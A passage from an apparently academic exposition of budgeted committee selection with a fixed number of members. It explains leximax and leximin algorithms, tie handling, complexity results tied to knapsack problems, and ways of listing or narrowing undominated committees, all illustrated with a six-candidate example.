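When committees are compared by their worst member only, the algorithm goes down the ranking and keeps track of the k cheapest candidates so far. It stops as soon as their total cost is at most W, and elects them. In the example, the top three cost 15. Among the top four, the three cheapest are b, c and d, who cost 12. Among the top five, they are c, d and e, who cost 9, so the algorithm elects {c, d, e}.

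No affordable committee has a worst member ranked above e, because all its members would have to be among the top four, and even the three cheapest of those exceed the budget together. The algorithm takes O(m log k) time if it stores the k cheapest candidates in a heap, a data structure that makes it quick to find and replace the most expensive one.

Other affordable committees dominate both of these results. Leximax and leximin never elect a dominated committee, and they take hardly any longer to compute.

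### Leximax

The leximax algorithm makes one pass down the ranking:

1. Start with an empty committee.
2. For each candidate in turn, find the cheapest committee that contains this candidate and everyone already taken.
3. If that committee is affordable, take the candidate. Otherwise, refuse the candidate.
4. Stop when the committee has k members.

| Candidate | Already taken | Cheapest committee with this candidate | Cost | Decision |
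|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | nobody | a, e, f | 9 | take |
| b | a | a, b, f | 12 | refuse |
| c | a | a, c, f | 11 | refuse |
| d | a | a, d, f | 10 | take |
| e | a, d | a, d, e | 11 | refuse |
| f | a, d | a, d, f | 10 | take |

The look-ahead in step 2 reserves enough money to fill the remaining places. A later part covers the simpler rule of taking any candidate whose cost fits the remaining budget.

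The algorithm never needs to reconsider a candidate it has refused. If it has taken a and then refuses b, every committee that contains both is over budget. Taking d afterwards can't change this, because any committee with a, b and d also contains a and b.

The algorithm also always fills all k places. An affordable committee exists at the start, and the algorithm takes a candidate only after finding an affordable committee that contains that candidate and everyone already taken. That committee can't contain a refused candidate, so enough affordable candidates always remain further down the ranking.

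An exchange argument proves that no affordable committee is better. Let X be the algorithm's committee, Y any other affordable committee, and z the highest-ranked candidate who belongs to only one of them. Suppose that z belongs to Y. The two committees have the same members above z, so Y contains z and everyone the algorithm had taken when it rejected z. Replacing Y's members below z with the cheapest candidates available can't raise the cost, so the new committee is also affordable. But the algorithm checked this same committee when it reached z and found it too expensive, which is a contradiction. So z belongs to X, and X has the better member at the first place where the two committees differ.

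A faster version keeps a complete, affordable committee throughout and improves it by exchanges:

1. Start with the k cheapest candidates as a provisional committee.
2. Go down the ranking. If the next candidate is already on the committee, confirm this member.
3. Otherwise, check whether the candidate could replace the most expensive unconfirmed member within the budget. If so, make the exchange and confirm the newcomer.

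In the example, the committee starts as {d, e, f}, which costs 6. Candidate a replaces d, which raises the cost to 9. Replacing e with b would raise it to 12, and replacing e with c would raise it to 11. Both are over budget, so neither b nor c joins. Then d returns in place of e, and the cost rises to 10. Replacing f with e would raise it to 11, so f stays and the result is {a, d, f}. A member that the algorithm removes always ranks below the current candidate, so the algorithm considers that member again later, as it does with d here.

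At each step the provisional committee is the cheapest one that contains all the confirmed members, so both versions make the same decisions. The faster version takes O(m + k log k) time to find the k cheapest candidates, sort them by cost and go down the ranking once.

The cost ceiling used when comparing best members only also applies here, and can be updated as the committee fills. It equals the budget minus the cost of the members already chosen and the cost of filling all but one of the open places with the cheapest remaining candidates. In the example, it starts at 7, falls to 3 when a joins and falls to 1 when d joins. It never rises, because anyone who can join a and d could also have joined a alone. A department hiring in order of rank could tell its committee after each decision how much the next person may cost.

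### Leximin

Leximin starts with the worst member, so the algorithm first finds how far down the ranking the group has to go:

1. Find the shortest top segment of the ranking whose k cheapest members cost at most W together.
2. Put the last candidate of that segment on the committee.
3. Subtract this candidate's cost from the budget, reduce the number of open places by one, and repeat with only the candidates who rank above this one.

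| Round | Open places | Budget left | Lowest cost of filling the open places from each top segment | New member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | a to c: 15; a to d: 12; a to e: 9 | e |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | a to b: 11; a to c: 9; a to d: 7 | d |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | a: 6; a to b: 5 | b |

The result is {b, d, e}, which costs exactly 10.

A later round can't fail for lack of money. The last candidate in the shortest segment must be one of its k cheapest members, since otherwise a shorter segment would have been enough. The other k − 1 cheapest members all rank higher, and the remaining budget covers them.

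Leximin prefers the algorithm's committee to any other affordable committee Y. The comparison depends on the first place where the two committees differ, counting from the worst member. Y's members from that place upwards fit the remaining budget, so the same number of the cheapest candidates in the top segment ending at Y's member there must also fit. The algorithm chose the shortest top segment for which this holds, so Y's member at that place must rank lower than the algorithm's.

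Repeating the worst-member search k times takes O(km log k) time. A single pass up the ranking is faster. It also starts with the k cheapest candidates. For each member from the bottom up, it checks whether the cheapest outsider who ranks higher could replace that member within the budget. If so, it swaps them, and otherwise it confirms the member. In the example, c replaces f, which raises the cost from 6 to 9. Then e and d stay, because replacing them with b would raise the cost to 12 or 11. After that, b replaces c at a total cost of 10, and b stays because replacing it with a would raise the cost to 11. This takes O(m log m) time, mostly to sort the candidates by cost.

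Both algorithms start from the same provisional committee, but the leximax algorithm includes every high-ranked candidate it can, while the leximin algorithm excludes every low-ranked candidate it can. In the example, the leximax algorithm therefore spends 6 of the 10 units on a, and the leximin algorithm spends 4 units more than necessary just to exclude f and then replace c with b.

### Other orders of comparison

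Bossert's theorem also allows rules that compare the members in other orders, such as second-best first. These rules need a different check. A candidate can be the second-best member of an affordable committee of three if its cost, plus the costs of the cheapest candidate ranked above it and the cheapest ranked below it, is within the budget. In the example, a can't be second-best because nobody ranks above it. For b, the cheapest committee is {a, b, f}, which costs 12 and is over budget. For c, it is {b, c, f}, which costs 10. This is the only affordable committee in which c is second-best, so the rule elects it.

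The same method works for any order of comparison and any committee size. The members already placed divide the ranking into separate stretches, and the cheapest way to complete the committee is to take the required number of cheapest candidates from each stretch. The algorithm makes at most km checks, one for each place and candidate, and each takes O(m) time, so the total is O(km²).

This method works for second-best first even though that rule doesn't satisfy fixed-cardinality responsiveness, because the method decides who fills each place on the final committee and never compares smaller committees. None of the lexicographic rules is hard to compute, so a group can choose among them by how well they suit its purpose.

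### When candidates tie in the ranking

If some candidates share a rank, committees are compared by how many members they have at each rank. Aziz and colleagues define leximax to rank the committee with more members at the top rank higher. If the committees are equal there, the next rank decides, and so on down. Leximin instead starts at the bottom rank and favors the committee with fewer members there, moving up a rank whenever the committees are equal.

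The algorithms still work if the group breaks each tie by putting the cheaper candidate first. Suppose that a and b tie for first place in the example. They cost 11 together, so a committee can include only one of them. If the leximax algorithm considers a first, it returns {a, d, f}. If it considers b first, it returns {b, c, f}. Both committees have one member from the top pair, but {b, c, f} is better because it also includes c, who ranks next. Choosing b instead of a saves one unit of money, which makes c affordable.

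An algorithm can always break ties in the collective ranking by placing cheaper candidates first. Replacing a committee's members from a tied group with the same number of the cheapest candidates in that group never raises the committee's cost or changes its standing, so the algorithm needs to consider only committees that use the cheapest members of each tied group. Among these, the ranking with ties broken by cost gives the same order as counting members from each tied group. For leximin, the algorithm therefore tries to remove the most expensive of the tied candidates first.

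Schäfer and colleagues also put the cheaper of equally good items first in a knapsack problem that doesn't fix the number of items. This rule doesn't help in some other problems, such as the matching problems in *A Greedy and Distributable Approach to the Lexicographic Bottleneck Assignment Problem* (2020), where workers, for example, are assigned to tasks so that the largest cost is as small as possible, then the second-largest, and so on. Suppose one assignment has costs of 5, 3, 3 and 3, and another has costs of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The first is better, but the pair that costs 5 may not be the same in both, and a greedy method that picks the wrong pair can end up with the worse assignment. The tied pairs cost the same, so neither can be put first for being cheaper.

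If the ranking has only two groups, such as acceptable and unacceptable candidates, leximax, leximin and dominance all favour the committee with the most acceptable members. If a, b and c are acceptable in the example, the algorithm considers them in the order c, b, a. It adds c and b, skips a, and fills the last place with f.

Ties can leave several equally good committees. If tied candidates also cost the same, the algorithm returns whichever it considers first, so the group should agree on a tie-breaker, such as drawing lots, before running it.

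Kemeny's method can also return several tied rankings. The group can run the algorithm on each ranking, but the resulting committees may differ, and neither leximax nor leximin can compare committees from different rankings.

### Why these problems are easy when the knapsack problem is hard

Leximax is a special case of the knapsack problem in which each candidate's score is double the next one's. The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, with or without a fixed number of items, but these scores make the leximax case easy to solve.

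With ordinary scores, taking a valuable candidate may be a mistake. If the scores are 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 and 0, for example, the best committee leaves out a. An algorithm therefore has to consider what it could achieve with and without a, then do the same for b, c and so on, so the number of possibilities can double with each candidate. With the leximax scores, a is worth more than all the others together. If an affordable committee can include a, the algorithm can ignore every committee without a.

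In practice, the leximax algorithm is better than putting these scores into general-purpose knapsack software. If the lowest score is 1, the top score with 100 candidates is about 6 × 10²⁹. Software that uses the usual double-precision format represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³, so with more than 53 candidates it may round away the difference between two committees' total scores.

Costs that grow this fast can also make a knapsack problem easy, whatever the scores. *Convex hulls of superincreasing knapsacks and lexicographic orderings* (2015) covers the case where each item weighs at least as much as all the lighter ones together, counting every available copy. Its algorithm finds the highest total score in time proportional to the number of items, but it doesn't fix how many items to choose. The costs in the example don't meet this condition, because c costs 4 while d, e and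 f together cost 6.

Besides extreme scores, the algorithms need a quick way to check whether any affordable committee contains a given set of members. With a single budget, they can add the costs of those members to the costs of the cheapest remaining candidates needed to fill the committee, then compare the total with the budget. If the group had to spend its budget exactly, this check would fail, and even deciding whether any permitted committee exists would be NP-hard.

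A second budget has the same effect. Aziz and Shah (2020), in *Participatory Budgeting*, allow for several limited resources, although they note that money is the only limit in most applications. Suppose that each candidate in the example also needs office hours, equal to 7 minus their cost in money, so that a needs 1 hour and f needs 6. A committee of three then needs 21 hours minus its cost. If only 11 hours are available, the committee must cost at least 10, but the money budget allows at most 10. Only {a, d, f}, {b, c, f} and {b, d, e} meet both limits. The look-ahead fails because the candidates who save the most money use the most hours. The same construction turns any problem of spending a budget exactly into one with two ordinary budgets, so the two-budget problem is NP-hard too.

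Membership rules can also make the question hard. Ianovski proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any committee satisfies a list of rules such as "at least one of these two candidates". His proof treats the candidates as points in a network and requires the committee to include at least one end of every link. Deciding whether k points are enough is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

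A group that has such rules as well as a budget can still use the leximax algorithm, because the proof that it finds the best committee doesn't depend on what makes a committee permissible. Instead of adding up the cheapest costs, the group needs another way to check whether a permitted committee exists, such as integer programming software. It would run one check at the start and then at most one for each candidate. Each check could be slow in the worst case, but the group would never have to compare the permitted committees with one another.

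## Finding every undominated committee

Leximax, leximin and the other rules in the last part each use a convention about which member matters most to pick one committee. A group that doesn't want to adopt such a convention can list all the undominated committees and choose among them using whatever it knows beyond the ranking. If each place scores strictly higher than the next, the winning committee is always undominated, so a group still arguing about scores can make the list before settling them. In the six-candidate example, the undominated committees are {a, d, f}, {b, c, f} and {b, d, e}.

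### Testing a committee with single replacements

With a strict ranking and one budget, we can tell whether a committee is undominated by checking single replacements instead of comparing it with every other committee. An affordable committee is undominated if and only if no outsider can replace a lower-ranked member within the budget.

For example, {b, d, f} costs 9, which is one unit under budget. Replacing d with c costs one more unit, so {b, d, f} is dominated. The committee {a, d, f} uses the whole budget, and every candidate outside it costs more than each member ranked below that candidate, so {a, d, f} is undominated.

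Replacing a member with a higher-ranked outsider, if the budget allows it, gives a committee that dominates the original. Conversely, suppose an affordable committee X dominates Y and they differ in r members. Pair the members found only in X with those found only in Y, matching them in order from best to worst. X's member ranks higher in each of the r pairs. Making all r exchanges turns Y into X, which is affordable, so together they cost no more than the money Y leaves over. If each exchange alone cost more than that, the total would too, so at least one exchange is affordable by itself.

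A computer can run this test in one pass up the ranking, keeping track of the most expensive committee member found so far. The committee is dominated if the cost of any outsider reached along the way is no more than that member's cost plus the unspent budget.

### Every committee on the list wins under some scores

The same test shows that the list contains no unnecessary committees, because for each undominated committee X, some scores that respect the ranking make X the only winner. One way to construct them is to set each candidate's score to the cost of the most expensive member of X ranked at or below that candidate's place. Candidates ranked below all of X's members get a very low score.

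For {b, c, f}, this gives a and b 5 points each, c 4 points, and d, e and f 1 point each. That committee then has 10 points, while {a, d, f} and {b, d, e} have 7 each. Some candidates next to each other in the ranking have equal scores, but because {b, c, f} wins outright, the group can add tiny differences between those scores without changing the winner.

To see why the construction always works, let s be the part of the budget that X leaves unspent. Each member of X scores at least its own cost. An outsider ranked above some member of X gets a score equal to the cost of one such member. Replacing that member with the outsider must break the budget, so the outsider scores less than its own cost minus s. The outsiders at the bottom also score less than this, because their scores are set very low. Suppose another affordable committee replaces r members of X. Its total minus X's total is then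 less than (its cost − X's cost) − r × s. The cost difference is at most s because the other committee is within budget, and r is at least 1, so the other committee has the lower total.

These scores are contrived, since they come from the costs of the committee they are meant to support. Being on the list therefore means only that someone could defend the committee with some set of scores, and the group still has to judge whether those scores are believable.

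### Candidates sorted into classes

Many groups do not have a full ranking. A hiring panel, for example, may only have graded its applicants as excellent, good or acceptable. Delort and colleagues start from q ordered classes like these. A committee's *count vector* lists the number of its members in each class, from best to worst. Dominance again depends on the number of members in the top class, in the top two classes together, and so on.

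Delort and colleagues reduce the search to a knapsack problem with several objectives and a fixed number of items. Each boundary between classes has its own objective, which is the number of committee members ranked above it.

Because the size of the committee is fixed, there is a simple way to solve this problem directly. As with tied candidates, only the cheapest members of each class matter:

1. Sort each class by cost and add up its cheapest one, two, three candidates, and so on.
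2. For each count vector with k members in total, add the sums for its classes. Discard the vector if a class has too few candidates or the total exceeds W.
3. Compare the remaining vectors in pairs and discard the dominated ones.

With k places and q classes, there are C(k + q − 1, q − 1) count vectors, because each corresponds to a way of arranging k identical markers and q − 1 dividers in a row. With ten places and four classes, there are 286 vectors and at most 40,755 pairwise comparisons, however many candidates there are.

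Suppose the six candidates form three classes, {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}. Three of the ten count vectors need three members from a class of two, which leaves seven:

| Count vector | Cheapest committee | Cost | Within the budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | a, b, d | 14 | no |
| (2, 0, 1) | a, b, f | 12 | no |
| (1, 2, 0) | b, c, d | 12 | no |
| (1, 1, 1) | b, d, f | 9 | yes |
| (1, 0, 2) | b, e, f | 8 | yes |
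| (0, 2, 1) | c, d, f | 8 | yes |
| (0, 1, 2) | d, e, f | 6 | yes |

The vector (1, 1, 1) dominates the other three affordable ones, so it is the only one left. Four affordable committees have this vector: {b, d, f} and the three that dominate it in the full ranking. The method returns {b, d, f} because it is the cheapest of the four. A group that has a full ranking should therefore not reduce it to classes just to get a shorter list.

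With classes, the list can also contain committees that cannot win under any scores. Suppose five places are open, the budget is 20, and there are plenty of candidates costing 6 in the top class, 4 in the middle class and 1 in the bottom class. Three count vectors are undominated: (0, 5, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 2), which cost 20, 19 and 20. Let t, u and v be the scores for the three classes, from best to worst. Two committees of the first type and one of the third have 3t + 10u + 2v points in total, while three committees of the second type have 3t + 9u + 3v. The first total is larger by u − v, which is positive, so the second type can never have the highest score. A group that tried many scores and collected the winners would therefore miss it.

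### Discarding partial committees early

The direct check becomes slow when there are many classes. Ten places and twelve classes give 352,716 count vectors and about 62 billion pairs. Delort and colleagues propose two algorithms that suit such cases. They describe both as polynomial and compare them in numerical tests.

The first algorithm uses dynamic programming, which builds solutions to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. In a problem like this, it can go through the candidates one at a time and record the undominated count vectors for each number of members and each amount of money. It can discard the dominated vectors because adding the same candidate to two partial committees raises the same counts in both.

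The second algorithm uses branch and bound. It decides whether to include each candidate in turn, and abandons a set of decisions when even an optimistic estimate of where they could lead is no better than a committee already found. For example, suppose that the search is using the full ranking of the six candidates, has found {b, d, e}, and now considers leaving out both a and b. An affordable committee chosen from c, d, e and f can have at most one member in the top three places, two in the top four and three in the top five. These limits hold even if no single committee reaches all of them. {b, d, e} reaches all of them and also has a member in the top two, so the search can skip all four committees that contain neither a nor b.

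### Sets of any size

Schäfer and colleagues study the same question for sets of items that may differ in size. They look for all undominated count vectors and also give two quick methods for finding a single one. Both methods sort the items and then take each item that fits the remaining budget.

The first method starts with the best quality level and, within a level, the cheapest item. Its result is always undominated. The second method starts with the cheapest items of all, so it returns the largest possible set at the lowest cost for that size. If this uses the whole budget, the result is undominated, because any other affordable set of that size must cost the same and no money is left for better items. If money is left over, the result can be dominated. For example, if the budget is 3, a poor item costs 2 and a good one costs 3, the second method takes the poor item, which leaves too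 little money for the good one.

Their main example has a budget of 6 and four items that cost 1, 2, 3 and 4, with quality rising with cost. The first method takes the items that cost 4 and 2, and the second takes those that cost 1, 2 and 3. A dynamic programme confirms that these are the only two undominated sets. For each budget limit from 0 to 6, it keeps a list of undominated sets and updates it as it considers each item in turn. After three items, the list for the limit of 6 contains only the set of all three. Adding the fourth item, which costs 4, leaves 2 for the others, which is best spent on the item that costs 2. Neither of the two sets dominates the other, because one has the best item and the other has more items.

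Fixing the size removes this conflict. The pair of items that cost 4 and 2 dominates every other affordable pair, and the three cheapest items are the only affordable set of three. In the six-candidate example, the two quick methods return {a, c} and {c, d, e, f}, neither of which has exactly three members.

Schäfer and colleagues prove that their dynamic programme takes O(m^(2q+1) × W) time for m items. The number of count vectors for sets of up to m items is C(m + q, q) − 1, which grows in proportion to m^q when q is fixed. The programme computes about m × W lists. Computing each list may require comparing every vector in one list with every vector in another, which takes up to m^(2q) steps.

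The factor W makes the running time depend on the unit of money, so entering costs in cents instead of euros multiplies the bound by a hundred. The direct check avoids this, even when the committee size is not fixed. For 30 items in four levels, there are at most 46,375 count vectors, and sums computed in advance give the cheapest set for each. Comparing all pairs then takes about m^(2q) steps, without the factor m × W.

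### How long the list can be

In a strict ranking, every class has one member. Taking the cheapest candidates from each class then doesn't reduce the number of committees to check, because there is no choice within a class and there are as many count vectors as committees.

The list can also be very long. Suppose the costs fall by one with each place, as in the example. A committee that dominates another has a smaller sum of places, so it costs more. If the budget W lies between the costs of the cheapest and the most expensive committee, the undominated committees are exactly those that cost W. None of them dominates another, because they cost the same. Any cheaper committee is dominated, because replacing some member with the candidate one place higher adds only one to the cost.

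If 20 candidates cost 20 down to 1 and the committee has ten places, there are 184,756 possible committees, with total costs from 55 to 155. Since there are only 101 different totals, at least one budget must give 1,830 or more undominated committees. The largest number, 5,448, occurs at a budget of 105. With 30 candidates and 15 places, the same counting argument shows that at least one budget gives 686,361 or more.

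No other costs can produce a longer list. Richard Stanley proved in 1980 that if no committee in a collection dominates another, the collection is no larger than the set of all committees with the middle sum of places. The maximum is 5,448 for a committee of ten from 20 candidates. It is 3 for a committee of three from six candidates, so the list in the running example is as long as it could be.

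In practice, the list is often much shorter because many candidates cost the same. An undominated committee always takes the highest-ranked candidates at each cost first, since swapping one for a better candidate at the same cost stays within the budget. A group filling ten places from a salary scale with four grades therefore needs to consider at most 286 committees, even if it has ranked hundreds of candidates without ties.

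### Turning the problem into one with ordinary objectives

Most methods for optimising several objectives use *Pareto dominance*, under which one solution dominates another if it is at least as good in every objective and better in at least one. Comparing count vectors this way doesn't work, because a committee can improve by swapping a middle-class member for a top-class one, which lowers its middle-class count. A large part of the research on such problems, known as ordinal optimisation, is about how to use the standard methods anyway.

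*Ordinal Optimization Through Multi-objective Reformulation* (Klamroth, Stiglmayr and Sudhoff, 2022) distinguishes between having many good elements and having few bad ones, using the example of cycling routes made up of safe, medium and unsafe streets. These aims can conflict when routes differ in length. For example, one route may have a street of each kind, while another has only a safe and an unsafe street. Counting good elements favours the first route because of its extra medium street, even though that street only makes the ride longer. Counting bad elements favours the second. The article proves that the two ways of counting agree whenever all solutions have the same number of elements, as committees of size k do.

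The reformulation replaces each class's count with the total number of members in that class and all lower classes. If a committee has n₁, n₂ and n₃ members in three classes, the new coordinates are n₁ + n₂ + n₃, n₂ + n₃ and n₃, and smaller numbers are better. In the example with three classes, (1, 1, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 1) becomes (3, 3, 1). The first committee is now better in the second coordinate and equal in the others, so it correctly dominates the second committee under ordinary Pareto dominance. Subtracting neighbouring totals recovers the original counts. Because every committee has k members, the first coordinate is always k, which leaves q − 1 objectives for q classes.

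The changes that count as improvements form a *cone*, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its elements. The running totals turn the cone for ordered classes into the cone for Pareto dominance. The set of permitted solutions doesn't change, so existing algorithms still apply. Klamroth and colleagues conclude that ordinal problems are in general no more complex than standard problems with several objectives.

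That is only modestly reassuring, because the standard problems can be very hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Objective Ordinal Unconstrained Combinatorial Optimization*, Figueira, Klamroth and colleagues (2024) note that these problems are generally NP-hard even when a solution may combine any elements, and look for special cases that are easy.

One easy case is when the group has not yet set its budget. It can then treat cost as another objective and look for every worthwhile trade-off between cost and quality. With three classes, the objectives are the cost, the number of members in the top class and the number in the top two classes. In *On a Cardinality Constrained Multicriteria Knapsack Problem*, Seipp, Ruzika and Paquete (2011) study a knapsack problem with a fixed number of items and three objectives, two of which take only whole numbers. They solve it efficiently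 with a local search, which moves from one solution to a neighbouring one. For a small committee, the table of count vectors already gives the lowest cost for each vector, so the group can see what every budget would buy. For instance, raising the budget from 10 to 12 would make (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) affordable.

### Shortening a long list

A group can shorten the list by giving some information about how far apart the candidates are. In the six-candidate example, the winner depends only on which of three gaps is largest. If the group agrees that the gap between a and b is at least as large as those between c and d and between e and f, only {a, d, f} remains. This judgment requires much less information than a full set of scores.

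Klamroth, Stiglmayr and Sudhoff Santos (2026), in *Adapting Polyhedral Dominance Cones to Ordinal Preference Structures*, develop this idea for ordered classes. For cyclists, plain dominance keeps both a route of nine safe streets and a route of one unsafe street, although most people would avoid such a long detour. The decision maker can therefore limit how many elements of one class are worth one element of the next. These limits widen the dominance cone, so more solutions can be compared and fewer remain undominated.

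Their limits are ratios between the values of neighbouring classes. Ratios make sense for routes, where an extra street always adds something unwanted. They suit committees of a fixed size less well, because adding the same number to every score changes the ratios but not the order of the committees. Conditions on the gaps between scores, like those in the six-candidate example, avoid this problem. Using the extra information also requires more computation. If the decision maker sets both a lower and an upper limit for each pair of neighbouring classes, the reformulated problem has 2^(q−1) objectives, which is 16 for five classes, compared with five for plain dominance.

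Instead of adding information, a group can look at a selection from the list. Weuste and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, examine how to choose one. A good selection is small, has no near-duplicates, and includes a committee close to each one on the full list. How close two committees are depends on the coordinates. If we count only how many members differ, replacing a with b is as big a change as replacing a with f. In running totals, the second change is five times as large.

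Weuste and Stiglmayr propose measuring distance in the running totals, so that a standard method applied to the reformulated problem gives the right selection for the original one. They also rescale each total so that the result doesn't depend on how one writes down the cone. With six classes and distances added up coordinate by coordinate, the distance from a to b is about 0.45, from e to f it is 1, and from a to f it is about 3.23. The rescaling is a geometric convention, and the votes give no reason to make the distance at the bottom more than twice the distance at the top, so a group choosing a committee could just as well leave the totals unscaled.

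Their study also covers a measure with a tolerance, under which one solution can represent another if none of its totals exceeds the other's by more than a given percentage. In the example, only {b, d, e} can represent the other two committees. It has no member in last place, and any percentage of zero is zero, so neither {a, d, f} nor {b, c, f}, which each have a member there, can represent it. If the group counted good members from the top instead, only {a, d, f} could represent the others, because the other two have nobody in first place. The first count therefore picks the leximin winner and the second picks the leximax winner. A group that lets software reduce the list this way may be adopting one of the conventions it drew up the list to avoid.

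Finding the best selection can also be hard. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) proves that three versions of the problem are NP-hard when the number of objectives is unlimited. With a strict ranking, each additional candidate adds an objective. A group with a long list would therefore usually do better to state one or two facts about the gaps between candidates, which shortens the list for reasons its members can discuss.

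## Maximising total score with a fixed number of members

A group that has numerical scores for its candidates can look for the affordable committee whose members' scores have the highest sum. This requires no convention about which member matters most. But finding that committee is hard for some scores, and its quality depends on the quality of the scores. The rules in a later part instead score a committee by how well it represents each voter.

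### The integer programme

Let s(c) be the score of candidate c, and let x(c) be 1 if c joins the committee and 0 if not. The problem is then an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem with linear conditions whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

maximise the sum of s(c)·x(c) over all candidates c

subject to: the sum of w(c)·x(c) is at most W, the sum of x(c) is exactly k, and every x(c) is 0 or 1

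Operations researchers call this the exact k-item knapsack problem. They more often study the version with at most k items, which Kellerer, Pferschy and colleagues (2000) treat in *Approximation algorithms for knapsack problems with cardinality constraints*. This version arises, for example, in cutting stock problems, where a factory cuts large pieces of material into smaller ones with little waste. Ulrich Pferschy later worked on committee selection with Klamler and Ruzika.

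Requiring an exact number of members can give a different answer from setting that number as a maximum. In the six-candidate example, with evenly spaced scores from 5 down to 0, the best affordable committee of at most three members is {a, c}, which totals 8, while no affordable committee of exactly three totals more than 7.

We can prove that the exact version is NP-hard by reduction from subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of n given positive whole numbers add up to exactly T. For each number z, we create a candidate who scores z and costs z + 1. We then add n stand-ins who score 0 and cost 1 each, and set k = n and W = T + n.

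Every committee has n members, so the extra units of cost always add up to n, and a committee is within budget exactly when its total score is at most T. The stand-ins fill any remaining places, so every selection of the numbers corresponds to a committee. The best total is therefore T if some of the numbers add up to T, and lower otherwise. An algorithm that always found the best committee quickly would also solve subset sum quickly.

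### A table of least costs

The proof relies on very large numbers. When the scores are small whole numbers, many committees have the same total, and an algorithm needs to remember only the cheapest of them. Mastrolilli and Hutter, in *Hybrid Rounding Techniques for Knapsack Problems*, describe a dynamic programme of this kind. Let C(j, t) be the least cost of choosing j candidates whose scores total exactly t:

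1. Set C(0, 0) to 0 and every other entry to infinity.
2. Consider the candidates one at a time. For candidate c, replace each C(j, t) with the smaller of its old value and the old C(j − 1, t − s(c)) + w(c). The first option leaves c out and the second includes c.
3. After the last candidate, find the largest t for which C(k, t) is at most W.

If the algorithm also records which option it used for each entry, it can trace the winning committee back from the end.

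For example, suppose candidates a to f score 10, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 1. The pairs {a, f} and {c, e} both total 11, but {a, f} costs 7 and {c, e} costs 6. If the algorithm considers d last, it can discard {a, f} before reaching d. Adding d brings either pair's total to 15, but {c, d, e} costs 9 and {a, d, f} costs 10.

The finished table also gives the solution for every other budget. With scores of 20, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 1 for candidates a to f, the best affordable committee is {a, d, f}, with 25 points. With one more unit of budget, c could replace d, raising the total to 29.

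The table has one row for each number of members up to k and one column for each possible total score up to a maximum S. The algorithm updates the table once for each of the m candidates, so it runs in O(mkS) time. The costs can be any positive amounts, including fractions, because the algorithm only adds and compares them.

If scores run from m − 1 for the first candidate down to 0 for the last, S is at most k(m − 1), so the algorithm takes O(k²m²) time. Choosing a committee of ten from 200 candidates takes about four million steps.

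With Borda totals from n voters, a candidate can have up to n(m − 1) points, which multiplies the running time by n. The running time is still polynomial if the input lists the ballots one by one, because the input then also grows with n. The group can shrink the table by subtracting the lowest total from every total and dividing by any common factor. In the six-candidate example, this turns 300, 280, 260, 240, 220 and 200 into 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

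The result depends on how the input presents the votes. A tally such as "60 voters rank them this way and 40 that way" can describe an enormous electorate in a few digits, so a running time proportional to n can be exponential in the length of the input. When votes are tallied this way, the problem is NP-hard for Borda totals. Two voters who both rank c first and put the others in opposite orders give c 2m − 2 points and everyone else m − 2, so each such pair raises c by m points relative to the others. With enough pairs for each candidate, an electorate can produce the scores in the subset sum proof, multiplied by m and with the same constant added to each. Neither change affects which committee of k members wins.

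### How much the scores decide

As explained earlier, the three undominated committees of the example tie under Borda's method, and other scores can make any of them win:

| Scores of a, b, c, d, e, f | Total of a, d, f | Total of b, c, f | Total of b, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 280, 260, 240, 220, 200 (Borda) | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| 20, 9, 8, 4, 3, 1 | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| 10, 9, 8, 4, 3, 1 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
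| 10, 9, 6, 5, 4, 0 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The second and third sets of scores differ only in the score of a. {a, d, f} wins if a scores more than 13, and {b, c, f} wins if a scores less. All 100 voters could agree on the ranking and on the other five scores and still get different committees depending on how far ahead they think a is.

So it matters whether the scores measure what the group cares about. Borda totals are convenient because they come from the same ballots as the ranking, but they only count how often voters placed a candidate above someone else, so they are weak evidence of how much better one candidate is than another. If all 100 voters had ranked the candidates a b c d e f, the totals would run from 500 down to 0 in steps of 100, and the three committees would still tie.

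As the example with eleven voters showed, the totals also depend on who else is on the ballot. Suppose the organisers add a candidate x who costs 11 and so can never win a place, and every voter ranks x directly between a and b. The Borda totals of a to f are now 360, 320, 300, 280, 260 and 240. The order of the six has not changed, but {a, d, f} now has 880 points and the other two committees have 860 each. If the voters placed x between c and d instead, {b, c, f} would win, and if they placed x between e and f, {b, d, e} would win. Anyone who can add candidates who cannot win may therefore be able to choose the committee. Removing unaffordable candidates before the count stops x from changing the result, but affordable candidates whom nobody wants can have the same effect.

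Other ways of awarding points can change the ranking. Ianovski discusses rules that give candidates points for their places on the ballots and add up the points of a committee's members. These rules include Bloc and the single non-transferable vote, which gives one point for each first place. On the example's ballots, Bloc gives a, b and c 60 points each and d, e and f 40 each, so {b, c, f} wins with 160. The single non-transferable vote gives 60 points to a, 40 to f and none to the rest, so {a, d, f} and {a, e, f} tie with 100.

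Marks are better evidence than rankings, provided that the voters use the same scale. If interviewers mark each applicant out of 20, the gaps between the average marks at least reflect a judgement about how far apart the applicants are. A group with only rankings can run the calculation with several plausible sets of scores. If the same committee wins each time, the choice of scores hardly matters. If the winning committee changes, the group needs to discuss the score gaps that change the result.

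### Where zero lies

When the committee size is fixed, adding the same number to every score does not change which committee is best. If each candidate gains t points, every committee of k members gains kt. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the best committee either. The group therefore only has to judge the relative sizes of the gaps between candidates, and does not have to define what a score of zero means.

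When the number of members isn't fixed, the position of zero on the score scale strongly affects which set is best. In the example, each candidate's cost is one more than their score on the scale from 5 to 0, so the total score of any set is its cost minus its number of members. The best set is therefore {a, c}, which spends the whole budget on as few members as possible.

With scores of 6 to 1, each candidate's score equals its cost, so all five sets that cost exactly 10 tie: {a, c}, {a, d, f}, {b, c, f}, {b, d, e} and {c, d, e, f}. With scores of 7 to 2, each member adds one point more than its cost, and {c, d, e, f} wins. The ranking and the gaps between scores are the same in all three cases.

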